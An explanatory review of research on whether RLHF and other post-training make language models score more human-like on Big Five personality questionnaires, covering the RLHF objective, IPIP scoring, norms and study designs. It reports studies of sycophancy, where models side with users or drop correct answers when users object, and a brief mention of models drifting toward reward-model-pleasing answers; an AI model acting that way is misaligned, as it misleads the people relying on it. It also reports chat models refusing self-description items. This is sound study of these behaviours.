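# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models more human-like in personality ratings?

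## Base models, chat models and personality questionnaires

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Psychologists and computer scientists now give these models personality questionnaires written for people, and compare the models' scores with human scores. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics*. They use "trait" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's answers, and make no claim about an inner life behind it.

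Most public chatbots have been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards answers people prefer. Whether RLHF also makes a model score more like a person on personality questionnaires depends a good deal on what "human-like" means, and researchers use the term in five different ways.

### From text prediction to a chat model

Training begins with an enormous amount of text from books, articles and websites. The model learns to give every possible next word a probability, based on the words so far. To write, it either picks each word at random according to those probabilities or always picks the most probable one. A model with only this training is a base model.

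A base model continues the text it is given and doesn't necessarily answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. A base model given a question may also simply add more questions of the same sort, which makes it hard to use with a questionnaire.

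Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model the format of answering requests. People write good answers to a range of requests, and the model trains on them by the same next-word prediction as before, usually learning to predict only the answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 requests at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chat models. The resulting model already behaves like an assistant.

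RLHF then changes which answers the assistant gives. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same request. The researchers split each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, so nine answers yielded 36 pairs. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a score for each answer instead of text. The difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a one-point difference means a 73% chance. The contractors whose rankings trained the reward model agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

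In the last step the chat model writes answers to fresh requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The aim fits in one formula:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

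- $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible answers to a request $x$.
- $D$ is the collection of requests. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, first over requests and then over the answers $y$ that the model writes.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's number for answer $y$ to request $x$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one that came out of SFT.
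- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the starting ones. It is zero when they are identical.
- $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, and a model trained solely to maximize the reward drifts into answers that score well but read badly. The penalty keeps the model close to the SFT model rather than the base model, so it does nothing to undo changes SFT has already made.

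Lambert also derives the formula's exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A mild preference in the reward model can therefore make divided questionnaire answers nearly unanimous. Suppose the starting model is evenly split between "accurate" and "inaccurate" for the statement "Sympathize with others' feelings", and the reward model scores "accurate" one point higher. With $\beta = 1$ the split becomes 73 to 27. With $\beta = 0.5$ it becomes 88 to 12, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the model almost never picks "inaccurate".

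Nobody trained InstructGPT to fill in questionnaires, though, so any effect on personality scores is a side effect. Nearly half of the requests in its preference data were for writing, and most of the others were for answers to questions, ideas, conversation or rewriting. The contractors were instructed to consider helpfulness, truth and the avoidance of harm, not to look for the answer a typical person would give. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Lambert describes the usual result as a warm and engaging style, which could well make a model score as more agreeable than most people.

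Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. In the exact solution to that objective, an answer's reward depends on the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability, so DPO can use this ratio in place of the reward. Training then increases the preferred answer's ratio relative to the rejected answer's in each pair. The two methods need not produce the same model. In RLHF the model learns from answers it has just generated, whereas basic DPO uses pairs collected beforehand, often from other models. DPO can also lower the probability of both answers in a pair, with the rejected one falling further, which can shift probability to answers that nobody compared. Lambert says the practical effect of this is not well known.

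The term "human feedback" is also used loosely now. Lambert reports that in most of the popular public datasets for DPO and similar methods, a strong language model rather than a person picks the winner of each pair. Post-training has also grown. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A difference between a base model and a modern chat model reflects all of this post-training, of which RLHF in the strict sense may be a small part or no part.

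### What a personality questionnaire contains

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five. People high in a trait agree with statements that measure it, such as "Am the life of the party" for extraversion, "Sympathize with others' feelings" for agreeableness, "Get chores done right away" for conscientiousness, "Have frequent mood swings" for neuroticism, and "Have a vivid imagination" for openness.

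These statements come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection that many studies use. Its questionnaires come in several lengths. *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006) shortened a 50-item questionnaire to 20 items, four per trait, and the Mini-IPIP6 adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility. The 44-item Big Five Inventory is another common choice. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) gave it to several language models by measuring the probability each model assigned to each answer option.

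People answering an IPIP questionnaire rate each statement on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". Under the IPIP instructions, respondents describe themselves as they are now, compared with people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. A language model has no sex, age or acquaintances, so it can pick an option but cannot make the comparison that gives a person's answer its meaning.

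Some statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers the score. By the IPIP scoring rule, "Very Inaccurate" earns 1 point and "Very Accurate" 5 on an ordinary item, with the order turned round on a reverse-keyed one. The points then add up to the scale score. Here are the four extraversion items of the Mini-IPIP6 with one invented set of answers:

| Statement | Keying | Answer | Points |
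|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | ordinary | Moderately Inaccurate | 2 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | ordinary | Moderately Accurate | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot | reverse | Moderately Inaccurate | 4 |
| Keep in the background | reverse | Neither Inaccurate nor Accurate | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **13** |

Many researchers divide by the number of items, which puts the score back on the five-point scale: 13 / 4 = 3.25.

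Reverse-keyed items guard against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. A model that picked "Very Accurate" for all four items here would get 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12, an average of 3, which is the midpoint of the scale. This only works when a scale has equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items. Three of the four openness items in the Mini-IPIP6 are reverse-keyed, so the same answers give 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, an average of 2, and the model appears low in openness.

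### Reading a score against a norm

A score of 3.25 means little without knowing how other people score. Norms provide that comparison by giving the average and spread of scores in a large human sample. Sibley and Pirie, who published norms for New Zealand, describe them as a baseline for judging how far a later sample departs from the population average. IPIP suggests calling a score "average" when it is within half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the sample's mean. If scores follow the bell curve, about 38% of people are average by this rule.

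The human average is often not the middle of the scale. *Depression, anxiety, and associated factors in patients with diabetes*, a medical study, cites Big Five Inventory figures from 132,515 American adults. Mean agreeableness ranged from 3.64 to 4.01, with standard deviations of 0.72 and 0.67, while mean extraversion ranged from 3.10 to 3.31. A model that always chose the middle option would score close to the American average on extraversion, but 0.9 to 1.5 standard deviations below the mean on agreeableness, which in a person would be clearly disagreeable.

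It is hard to choose a human sample to compare a language model with. IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* calls most ready-made norms misleading, because it is rarely clear that the people being compared belong to the population the norms came from. It recommends computing norms from one's own sample. That is simple enough for a group of students, but a language model belongs to no human population, so the researcher has to choose one. The same model can look average compared with one group and unusual compared with another.

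### Five meanings of "human-like"

Studies that call a model's scores human-like may be testing any of the following.

1. **Average scores near the human average.** The researcher sets the model's mean on each trait beside a norm. When Pellert and colleagues report that their models' scores on traits such as narcissism fell within the range of normal human populations, they are making a claim of this sort.
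2. **A human-like spread of answers.** People differ. If the researcher runs a model many times, or gives it many different roles to play, its answers should vary about as much as theirs do.
3. **Human-like relations among items and traits.** People who call themselves the life of the party tend not to say that they keep in the background. Patterns like this are part of what justifies adding the items into one score. Ye and colleagues raise the wider issue of construct equivalence, which is whether "personality" means the same thing in a model as in a person.
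4. **Scores that match how human observers rate the model.** People talk with the model or read its output, rate its personality, and the researcher compares their ratings with the model's self-report.
5. **Accurate prediction of what real people answer.** The researcher describes a person or a group to the model and checks its answers against the ones those people actually gave.

Consistency across repetitions (reliability) and evidence that a score measures what its name promises (validity) matter for all five.

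Success on one of these does little to guarantee success on the others. In an example with invented numbers, five people have filled in the extraversion scale. Two models each receive a short description of every person and are asked to answer as that person would.

| Person | Own score | Flat model | Backwards model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 1.75 | 3.25 | 4.75 |
| Accountant | 2.50 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
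| Nurse | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Teacher | 4.00 | 3.25 | 2.50 |
| Auctioneer | 4.75 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| **Average** | **3.25** | **3.25** | **3.25** |

Both models match the human average exactly. The flat model gives everyone the same rating, so its ratings have no spread. The backwards model matches the human spread exactly but rates the librarian as the loudest person. Its predictions are off by 1.8 points on average, compared with 0.9 for the flat model. A researcher would therefore prefer the flat model if they looked only at the size of the errors, but the backwards model if they looked only at the spread.

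A model can also get an ordinary score when its answers to different items don't fit together the way people's do. Suppose a model answers "Very Accurate" to both party statements and to "Don't talk a lot", and "Moderately Accurate" to "Keep in the background". Hardly anyone would describe themselves that way, but the points add up to 5 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 13, the same total as in the hand-scored example above.

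The worked case with $\beta$ suggests how RLHF might affect human-likeness differently under each of these meanings. If RLHF concentrates probability on the answers that labellers like, it should tend to narrow the spread. The average would move towards or away from the human average, depending on where the base model started and how closely a well-liked assistant resembles an ordinary person. This expectation comes only from the formula and needs to be tested against measured scores.

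### Self-ratings and observers' ratings

A model's rating of itself and people's ratings of the model are different measurements, even when both use identical statements. Psychologists collect both kinds for people too. In *Not the Cat's Meow?*, a study of dating photographs, women looked at pictures of men and rated them on items from a short form of the Big Five Inventory. The men might have rated themselves quite differently. A model's self-report is the option it picks when a statement about itself appears in the prompt. An observer rating depends on what the model wrote in conversation and on who read it, so a chat model could call itself reserved even if everyone who uses it finds it talkative.

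"Human ratings" is an ambiguous phrase in this debate. It can mean people's self-reports, which are used to build norms, in which case the comparison is between a model's description of itself and people's descriptions of themselves. It can also mean observers' ratings of the model, which are compared with the model's description of itself. The rankings used in RLHF are human judgements too, but the raters judge which answer is better and don't have to say what personality it shows.

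## Choosing models that isolate the effect of human feedback

Measuring how RLHF affects a personality score requires two models that differ in little besides RLHF. A base model and its chat version differ in all of post-training, which usually includes SFT, preference tuning, examples of refusing harmful requests, and a chat format with special markers around each turn. Any of these could change the score. For example, a model that has learned to refuse help with revenge will probably also disagree with a questionnaire statement about enjoying revenge, and the score alone won't show whether that response came from SFT examples or from a reward model.

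Part of the change may have nothing to do with personality. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which tracks models' one-word answers to 96 prompts through successive stages of training, attributes part of the change from base model to SFT model to "learning to answer at all". A base model that picks options roughly at random will score near the middle of the scale on every trait. Almost any training in answering questions could then move its scores in whatever direction the training examples lean.

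### Four ways to choose the models

| Comparison | What differs between the models | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated base and chat models | Developer, size, pretraining text and all post-training | Whether chat models as a group score differently |
| A base model and its own chat version | All post-training | The combined effect of post-training |
| Checkpoints after each training stage | One more stage each time | At which stage the score moved, for that order of stages |
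| Copies saved after different amounts of RLHF | The amount of RLHF | Whether the score keeps moving as RLHF goes on |

Comparisons of unrelated models are the easiest to make, but they reveal the least about the effect of human feedback because the models differ in other ways too. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) gave nine models TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. A model's score on a trait is the percentage of questions for which it prefers an option typical of someone high in that trait, so guessing would give about 50. The five chat models averaged 78.3 on agreeableness and 32.8 on extraversion, while the four base models averaged 66.7 and 46.9. But the chat models included GPT-4 and the base models included Gemma-2B, a far smaller model from another company, so post-training, size and training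 text may each explain some of the gap. Comparing successive commercial releases poses a similar problem, because outsiders can't check everything the company changed between them. *RealBehavior* (2023) nevertheless attributes an imbalance between traits in OpenAI's text-davinci models to RLHF.

Comparing a base model with its own chat version removes differences in size and pretraining. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the Big Five Inventory to six such pairs, all small models. The chat versions scored as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, with no clear difference in extraversion or conscientiousness. Han and colleagues describe the gaps as about 1.5 standard deviations for openness, 0.5 for agreeableness and 1 for neuroticism, but their regression doesn't support those sizes. It uses trait scores to predict whether a model is a chat model,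 so its coefficients measure changes in the odds of being a chat model, not differences in trait scores between the two groups.

They call the cause "instructional alignment", a term that covers RLHF, DPO and instruction tuning. At least one of their six chat models, OLMo 2 7B, had no RLHF in the strict sense. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its developers used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from checking whether an answer is correct. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) says that comparisons of this kind "bundle stages and cannot locate a change".

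Lee and colleagues also compared four base models with their chat versions. The table below shows each chat version's raw score minus its base model's, using the first of the three prompt wordings they tried, next to the average they published.

| Trait | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 7B | Average from raw scores | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +21.6 | +5.5 | +7.5 | +19.1 | +13.4 | +12.90 |
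| Conscientiousness | +8.6 | +1.3 | −2.1 | +38.5 | +11.6 | +14.85 |
| Extraversion | −10.7 | −16.3 | −12.2 | −17.8 | −14.3 | −14.78 |
| Neuroticism | +9.4 | +10.5 | +6.8 | −21.2 | +1.4 | −4.48 |
| Openness | −10.1 | −23.8 | −12.0 | +4.8 | −10.3 | −7.65 |

TRAIT also covers the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, where the published averages fall by 26.28, 19.98 and 22.95 points.

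The published average suggests that chat models are less neurotic than their base models, but three of the four scored higher on neuroticism. Averaged over all three prompt wordings, neuroticism rises by about 7 points. OLMo 7B had the only large fall, and its base version scored within three points of 50 on five of the eight traits, much as a model that was guessing would. Much of its 38.5-point gain in conscientiousness may therefore come from learning to answer the questions.

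The two studies' results also differ. Extraversion fell in all four of Lee and colleagues' pairs, and openness fell in three. In Han and colleagues' six pairs, extraversion showed no clear change and openness rose. The studies used different tests as well as different models, so the direction of a "post-training effect" depends partly on the questionnaire.

### From Llama 2 to Tulu 2, one stage at a time

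In their more informative comparison, Lee and colleagues follow a single model through two stages of training. Llama2-7B is the base model. Tulu2-7B-SFT is the same model after supervised fine-tuning on Tulu2Mix, a collection of instructions and answers. Tulu2-7B-DPO is the SFT model after DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of preferred and rejected answers.

| Trait | Llama2-7B | Tulu2-7B-SFT | Tulu2-7B-DPO | Change after SFT | Change after DPO | Change after DPO, mean of three wordings |
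|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 51.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | +22.9 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 75.6 | 86.0 | 85.2 | +10.4 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Extraversion | 56.3 | 33.4 | 35.0 | −22.9 | +1.6 | −0.3 |
| Neuroticism | 34.6 | 18.1 | 20.8 | −16.5 | +2.7 | +1.8 |
| Openness | 68.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 | −8.2 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Psychopathy | 56.6 | 6.8 | 5.4 | −49.8 | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| Machiavellianism | 47.8 | 12.4 | 13.0 | −35.4 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
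| Narcissism | 46.3 | 8.6 | 8.8 | −37.7 | +0.2 | −1.2 |

Almost all of the change came with SFT. The changes after DPO were so small that their direction depended on the wording of the prompt for agreeableness, extraversion and several other traits.

The heading of the published version of this table gives the changes as percentages, but the raw scores show that they are points on the 0–100 scale. Agreeableness, for example, rose from 51.8 to 74.7, which is 22.9 points, or a relative rise of 44%. The accompanying text does use relative change when it reports that the Dark Triad fell by 81.1% on average. In points, the three traits fell by an average of 41. The caption also reverses the subtraction, so read literally, it would mean that SFT made the model less agreeable.

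Lee and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They trained a classifier on TRAIT's questions and used it to label each training example with a trait and a level, high or low. For the SFT data, they subtracted the share of low examples from the share of high ones. For UltraFeedback, they calculated this balance separately for the preferred and rejected answers and took the difference, since DPO learns from the contrast between them.

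In the SFT data, the balance had the same sign as the score change for all eight traits except narcissism. In UltraFeedback, every balance was within 0.0043 of zero, so a model could learn very little about these traits from the pairs, which fits the flat scores after DPO. The size of the balance in the SFT data was a poorer match for the size of the score change. Openness had by far the most lopsided data, at −31.07, but fell by only 8.2 points, whereas agreeableness rose by 22.9 points on a balance of +0.80. The correlation between the data and the average scores for the four base and chat pairs was 0.79, but only after Lee and colleagues dropped openness as an outlier, which left seven data points.

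The paper concludes that preference tuning has a marginal effect on personality, but its raw scores contain a counterexample. Starting from Mistral-7B, SFT raised neuroticism from 18.2 to 23.1, averaged over the three wordings, and DPO then raised it to 40.0 in Zephyr-7B. DPO also lowered agreeableness by 6.5 points and openness by 8.4, while SFT had left agreeableness unchanged. It is safer to conclude that DPO had little effect on Tulu 2 but a considerable effect on Zephyr.

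Neither sequence tests RLHF, because both use DPO and the labels in UltraFeedback came from a language model. The models all date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which makes them much smaller than current chatbots. Each comes from a single training run, so nobody can tell how much the scores would vary if the developers repeated it. Llama2-7B's agreeableness score of 51.8 is close to guessing, so some of the 22.9-point rise is open to the same doubt as OLMo's gains.

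The comparison bears only on average scores, too, and doesn't show whether SFT brought them any closer to people's.

### Newer models with a checkpoint for every stage

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report Big Five scores separately after SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Such a study could use OLMo 3, Tülu 3 or SmolLM3, which have public checkpoints from after each stage. Researchers have used these checkpoints to study related traits, including emotion concepts in *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025).

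The closest of these traits to agreeableness is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it with three tests at every stage. In one test the user describes their background and beliefs and then asks which of two positions the model supports. The figures are the percentages of answers that sided with the user:

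| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Yang and colleagues argue that preference tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. On every test, the SFT model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned model, and preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

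The 92% figure makes their case look stronger than it is, because it includes agreement that existed before any post-training. The OLMo 3 base model already had 88% of the DPO model's score on this test. Counting the points gained at each stage is more revealing. In Tülu 3, DPO added 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained between the base model and the preference-tuned one, more than a third. OLMo 3's largest gain, 11.7 points, came after DPO, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT produced most of the gain in SmolLM3, but this pattern doesn't hold for all three models.

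Average scores can also miss changes made by a training stage. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* examines how assigned personas alter models' responses. In OLMo 3, DPO changed these effects about as much as SFT had (0.87 against 0.89, each relative to the size of the effects before that stage). Much of DPO's change was in the strength of the effects, since multiplying them all by the same factor accounted for 73% of it, as measured by squared error. This matters when human-likeness is judged by the spread of scores, because a model could keep the same average through DPO and still react much more strongly to an assigned persona, such as a shy librarian.

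### What a stage inherits from the one before

Even a full set of checkpoints doesn't give each stage's effect in isolation, since every stage starts from whatever the previous one left behind. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, make this point and designed an experiment around it. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and built training sets in which one group's answers made up anything from 0% to 100%. They then trained three base models along five paths:

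- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

All five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the training answers. Applying SFT, then DPO, then GRPO exaggerated it least, while using the same three methods with DPO last exaggerated it strongly. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that most of its sampled answers agree, which leaves GRPO with few differences to reward. If a trait score doesn't change after a final stage of reinforcement learning, the method may have little effect on that trait, or DPO may have already made the answers too similar for reinforcement learning to change the score.

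Preferences from earlier training stages can also persist, depending on the method used later. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of SFT on balanced answers removed a lopsided SFT model's preference, while DPO on balanced data left it largely unchanged. In their main experiment, they therefore used balanced data in every stage before the last, so that the stage under study began from a nearly neutral model. A personality study could borrow this control by starting RLHF from SFT models with deliberately different trait scores.

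*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) maps 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints and shows that Instruct-SFT starts from Think-SFT, a version its developers had already fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning. Subtracting the base model's score from Instruct-SFT's score therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT, although the name suggests only one. The same family includes "RL-Zero" models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. These models separate reinforcement learning from SFT, but their training targets areas such as mathematics, code and following instructions, so they can't show the effect of human approval.

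### Varying the amount of RLHF

The most direct design is to save copies of one model during RLHF and test them all. This keeps SFT, data and chat format constant, so a score that rises steadily with more RLHF is hard to attribute to anything else. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, compared models after different numbers of RLHF steps, using test questions written by language models. Lee and colleagues later compared TRAIT with 8,000 of the yes/no personality items, which ask whether a statement is "something you would say".

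The study by Perez and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. As Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, it found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. A finding that RLHF made no difference in one company's models may therefore not hold for another's.

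Yao and colleagues think part of the disagreement comes from measurement. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and found that every base model gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave it more weight when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent from the base models but appeared in every post-trained one. Both behaviours are called sycophancy, but the first comes from pretraining and the second from post-training. Similarly, "agreeableness" on a questionnaire and "agreeableness" in a conversation could be different behaviours that come from different stages of training.

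Most recent studies that use the saved-copies design do not examine training on human feedback. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) scores OLMo 2 1B for social bias every 200 steps during its final stage of training. The score was 0.599 after DPO, 0.598 after 200 steps of reinforcement learning and 0.594 after 1,200. The score barely changed, but the model was rewarded for verifiably correct answers, and there is no obvious reason why that would change its social attitudes.

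Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, come closest to RLHF proper. They trained reward models on preference data and used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, as well as DPO and a related method. Their two standard datasets were UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected for RLHF. They saved models throughout training and classified the models' answers to 550 questions, on topics such as immigration and abortion, as supporting, neutral or opposing.

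Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set the models' pattern of answers early in training. For example, one Llama 3 model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38 during SFT, and nearly all of that rise came in the first 9% of training steps. Bhatia and colleagues describe the later effect of preference training as minimal. That description fits abortion, where PPO on UltraFeedback raised support by 0.05, better than climate change, where it raised support by 0.20.

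Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets differ mainly in style, so they built pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. On immigration, DPO then raised support by 0.53 when the supportive answer was preferred, while PPO changed it by 0.00 on the same pairs. They attribute PPO's result to the penalty for departing from the SFT model, the $\beta$ term in the RLHF formula. With a smaller $\beta$, PPO moved the answers further.

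This is a serious problem for treating Tulu 2's DPO result as a result about RLHF. The two methods can produce different results from identical data, and each depends on a setting that varies between developers. Bhatia and colleagues' set-up would need few changes to test this directly for personality: a personality questionnaire in place of the political questions, preference pairs labelled by people, several values of $\beta$, and a control copy that gets the same amount of extra SFT instead of RLHF.

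## Giving the same questionnaire to a base model and a chat model

A base model and its chat version can get different scores because the test works differently on each. A chat model may refuse to describe itself, while a base model may not treat the item as a question. Errors like these affect all five meanings of "human-like", because researchers test each one on the recorded answers.

### Wording the item and listing the options

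An item such as "Am the life of the party" isn't yet a prompt. The researcher has to add an instruction, a set of options and a cue for the answer. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, took three ready-made prompts from earlier studies:

- a statement about "you", with lettered options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate"
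- a description of some person, with a numbered scale for how much that person is like the model
- a bare request for a number from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning "agree" and 5 "disagree"

The word "you" in a personality questionnaire can refer to different subjects for a base model and a chat model. Post-training gives a chat model an assistant character to describe, whereas a base model continues a document in which anybody might be filling in the form. Some prompts also change who is being described. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, told chat models to respond as if they were a human taking a personality test, which invites them to describe a person rather than the assistant.

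The order of the options matters because models often favour a position or a letter regardless of which answer it stands for. The usual remedy is to ask each item twice, reversing the options the second time, and average the two scores.

The researcher must also decide how many items to put in a prompt. If each prompt contains only one item, each answer is independent of the rest. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for personality testing, instead keeps every earlier question and answer in the prompt, as in a real conversation. An early answer can then influence later ones, and a long list of items can push chat models towards more desirable answers.

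### Reading the answer

Base models tend to continue a questionnaire instead of answering it, so it is hard to get their ratings by letting them write and looking for one of the answer options in the text. Gupta and colleagues tested only chat models for this reason.

Alternatively, the researcher can end the prompt where the answer should begin and read the probability the model gives to each option. A base model has these probabilities whether or not it would have gone on to answer, so this is the fairer way to compare it with a chat model. It requires access to the probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

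The five probabilities can become a score in two ways. One takes the most probable option. The other takes an average weighted by probability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the option worth $k$ points. The division is necessary because the model also gives some probability to words that aren't options. In this invented example, three models respond to "Am the life of the party":

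| Model | Very Accurate (5) | Moderately Accurate (4) | Neither (3) | Moderately Inaccurate (2) | Very Inaccurate (1) | Score from top option | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 5 | 3.34 |
| Chat model A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 5 | 4.87 |
| Chat model B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 3 | 3.34 |

Model A has the same extraversion score as the base model when each model is scored by its most likely answer, while model B scores two points lower. With probability-weighted averages, model B matches the base model and model A scores 1.53 points higher. RLHF might produce a model like A if it only made the model more certain of an answer it already favoured. Scoring by the most likely answer would miss that change.

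A base model may also give the five options a combined probability of only a few percent. The division hides this, so a careful study also reports the combined probability.

Researchers also have to choose between measuring the probability of an option's letter and the probability of its full text. Letters are simpler, but a small model may not connect "(A)" with the words beside it. Full text avoids that problem, but a long option such as "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" has a lower probability just for being long. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tried both methods in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*. For full text, they multiplied the probabilities of an option's $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) and took the $n$th root, which makes options of different lengths comparable.

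### Base models that ignore the statement

Song and colleagues gave about 1,000 IPIP items to five base models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Most of the models picked the same option for nearly every item. GPT-NeoX-20B chose "Very Accurate" for 98.9% of items when the researchers scored its answers by letter, but "Very Inaccurate" for 99.8% when they scored them by full text.

The averages nevertheless looked plausible. About 56% of the items were scored normally and the rest were reverse-keyed, so a model that agreed with everything scored 3.38 on openness, close to the human average of 3.44. The match was worse on agreeableness, where the model scored 2.92 and humans averaged 3.66. The spread could also look right. When scored by letter, OPT-30B chose "Moderately Inaccurate" for 93% of items, which reverse-keying turned into a mixture of 2s and 4s. Its standard deviations across items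 were between 0.99 and 1.23, compared with 0.98 to 1.13 for humans.

Testing whether RLHF moves average scores closer to people's can be misleading. A base model whose answers don't depend on what the items say can still score near the human average by chance. If the chat model's answers do depend on the items, but it answers as a polite assistant would, RLHF would then seem to have made the model less human-like.

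When Song and colleagues left the statement out of the prompt, the model still chose the option it had been choosing with statements included. They corrected for this bias by dividing each option's probability by its probability without the statement. Suppose "Very Accurate" has a probability of 0.28 with the statement and 0.35 without it, while "Moderately Accurate" has 0.22 and 0.11. The ratios are 0.8 and 2, so the statement has made "Moderately Accurate" more likely, even though "Very Accurate" still has the higher raw probability.

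The correction made the answers more varied, but they now changed with the order of the options. GPT-Neo-2.7B's conscientiousness score, for example, went from 3.14 to 3.60. Stability under reordering does not prove that a model's answers depend on the question. Before the correction, answers scored by full text barely changed when the options were reordered, because the content of the statements had no effect on them.

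These models are several years old, and newer base models are much better at multiple-choice questions. The empty prompt is still worth running because it takes only one extra query per prompt wording.

### Refusals, chat format and temperature

Many chat models decline to answer items about themselves, on the grounds that an AI has no feelings or preferences. Lee and colleagues measured this in eight post-trained models while comparing their TRAIT questionnaire with older ones. On the Big Five Inventory, the models refused 53.9% of items when they could write freely and 30.8% when they had to choose an option.

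Refusals also changed between training stages. The table gives the percentage of Big Five Inventory items that Tulu 2 refused under each of three prompt wordings:

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 after SFT | 100 | 54.5 | 11.4 |
| Tulu 2 after DPO | 100 | 97.7 | 95.5 |

DPO had barely changed this model's TRAIT scores, but on the Big Five Inventory with the third wording, it cut usable answers from 39 out of 44 to two. Scoring only the written answers would mean comparing a nearly complete questionnaire with two items. Scoring by option probabilities gives scores for the missing items, but those scores describe answers the model would almost never give, so the refusal rate should be reported with them.

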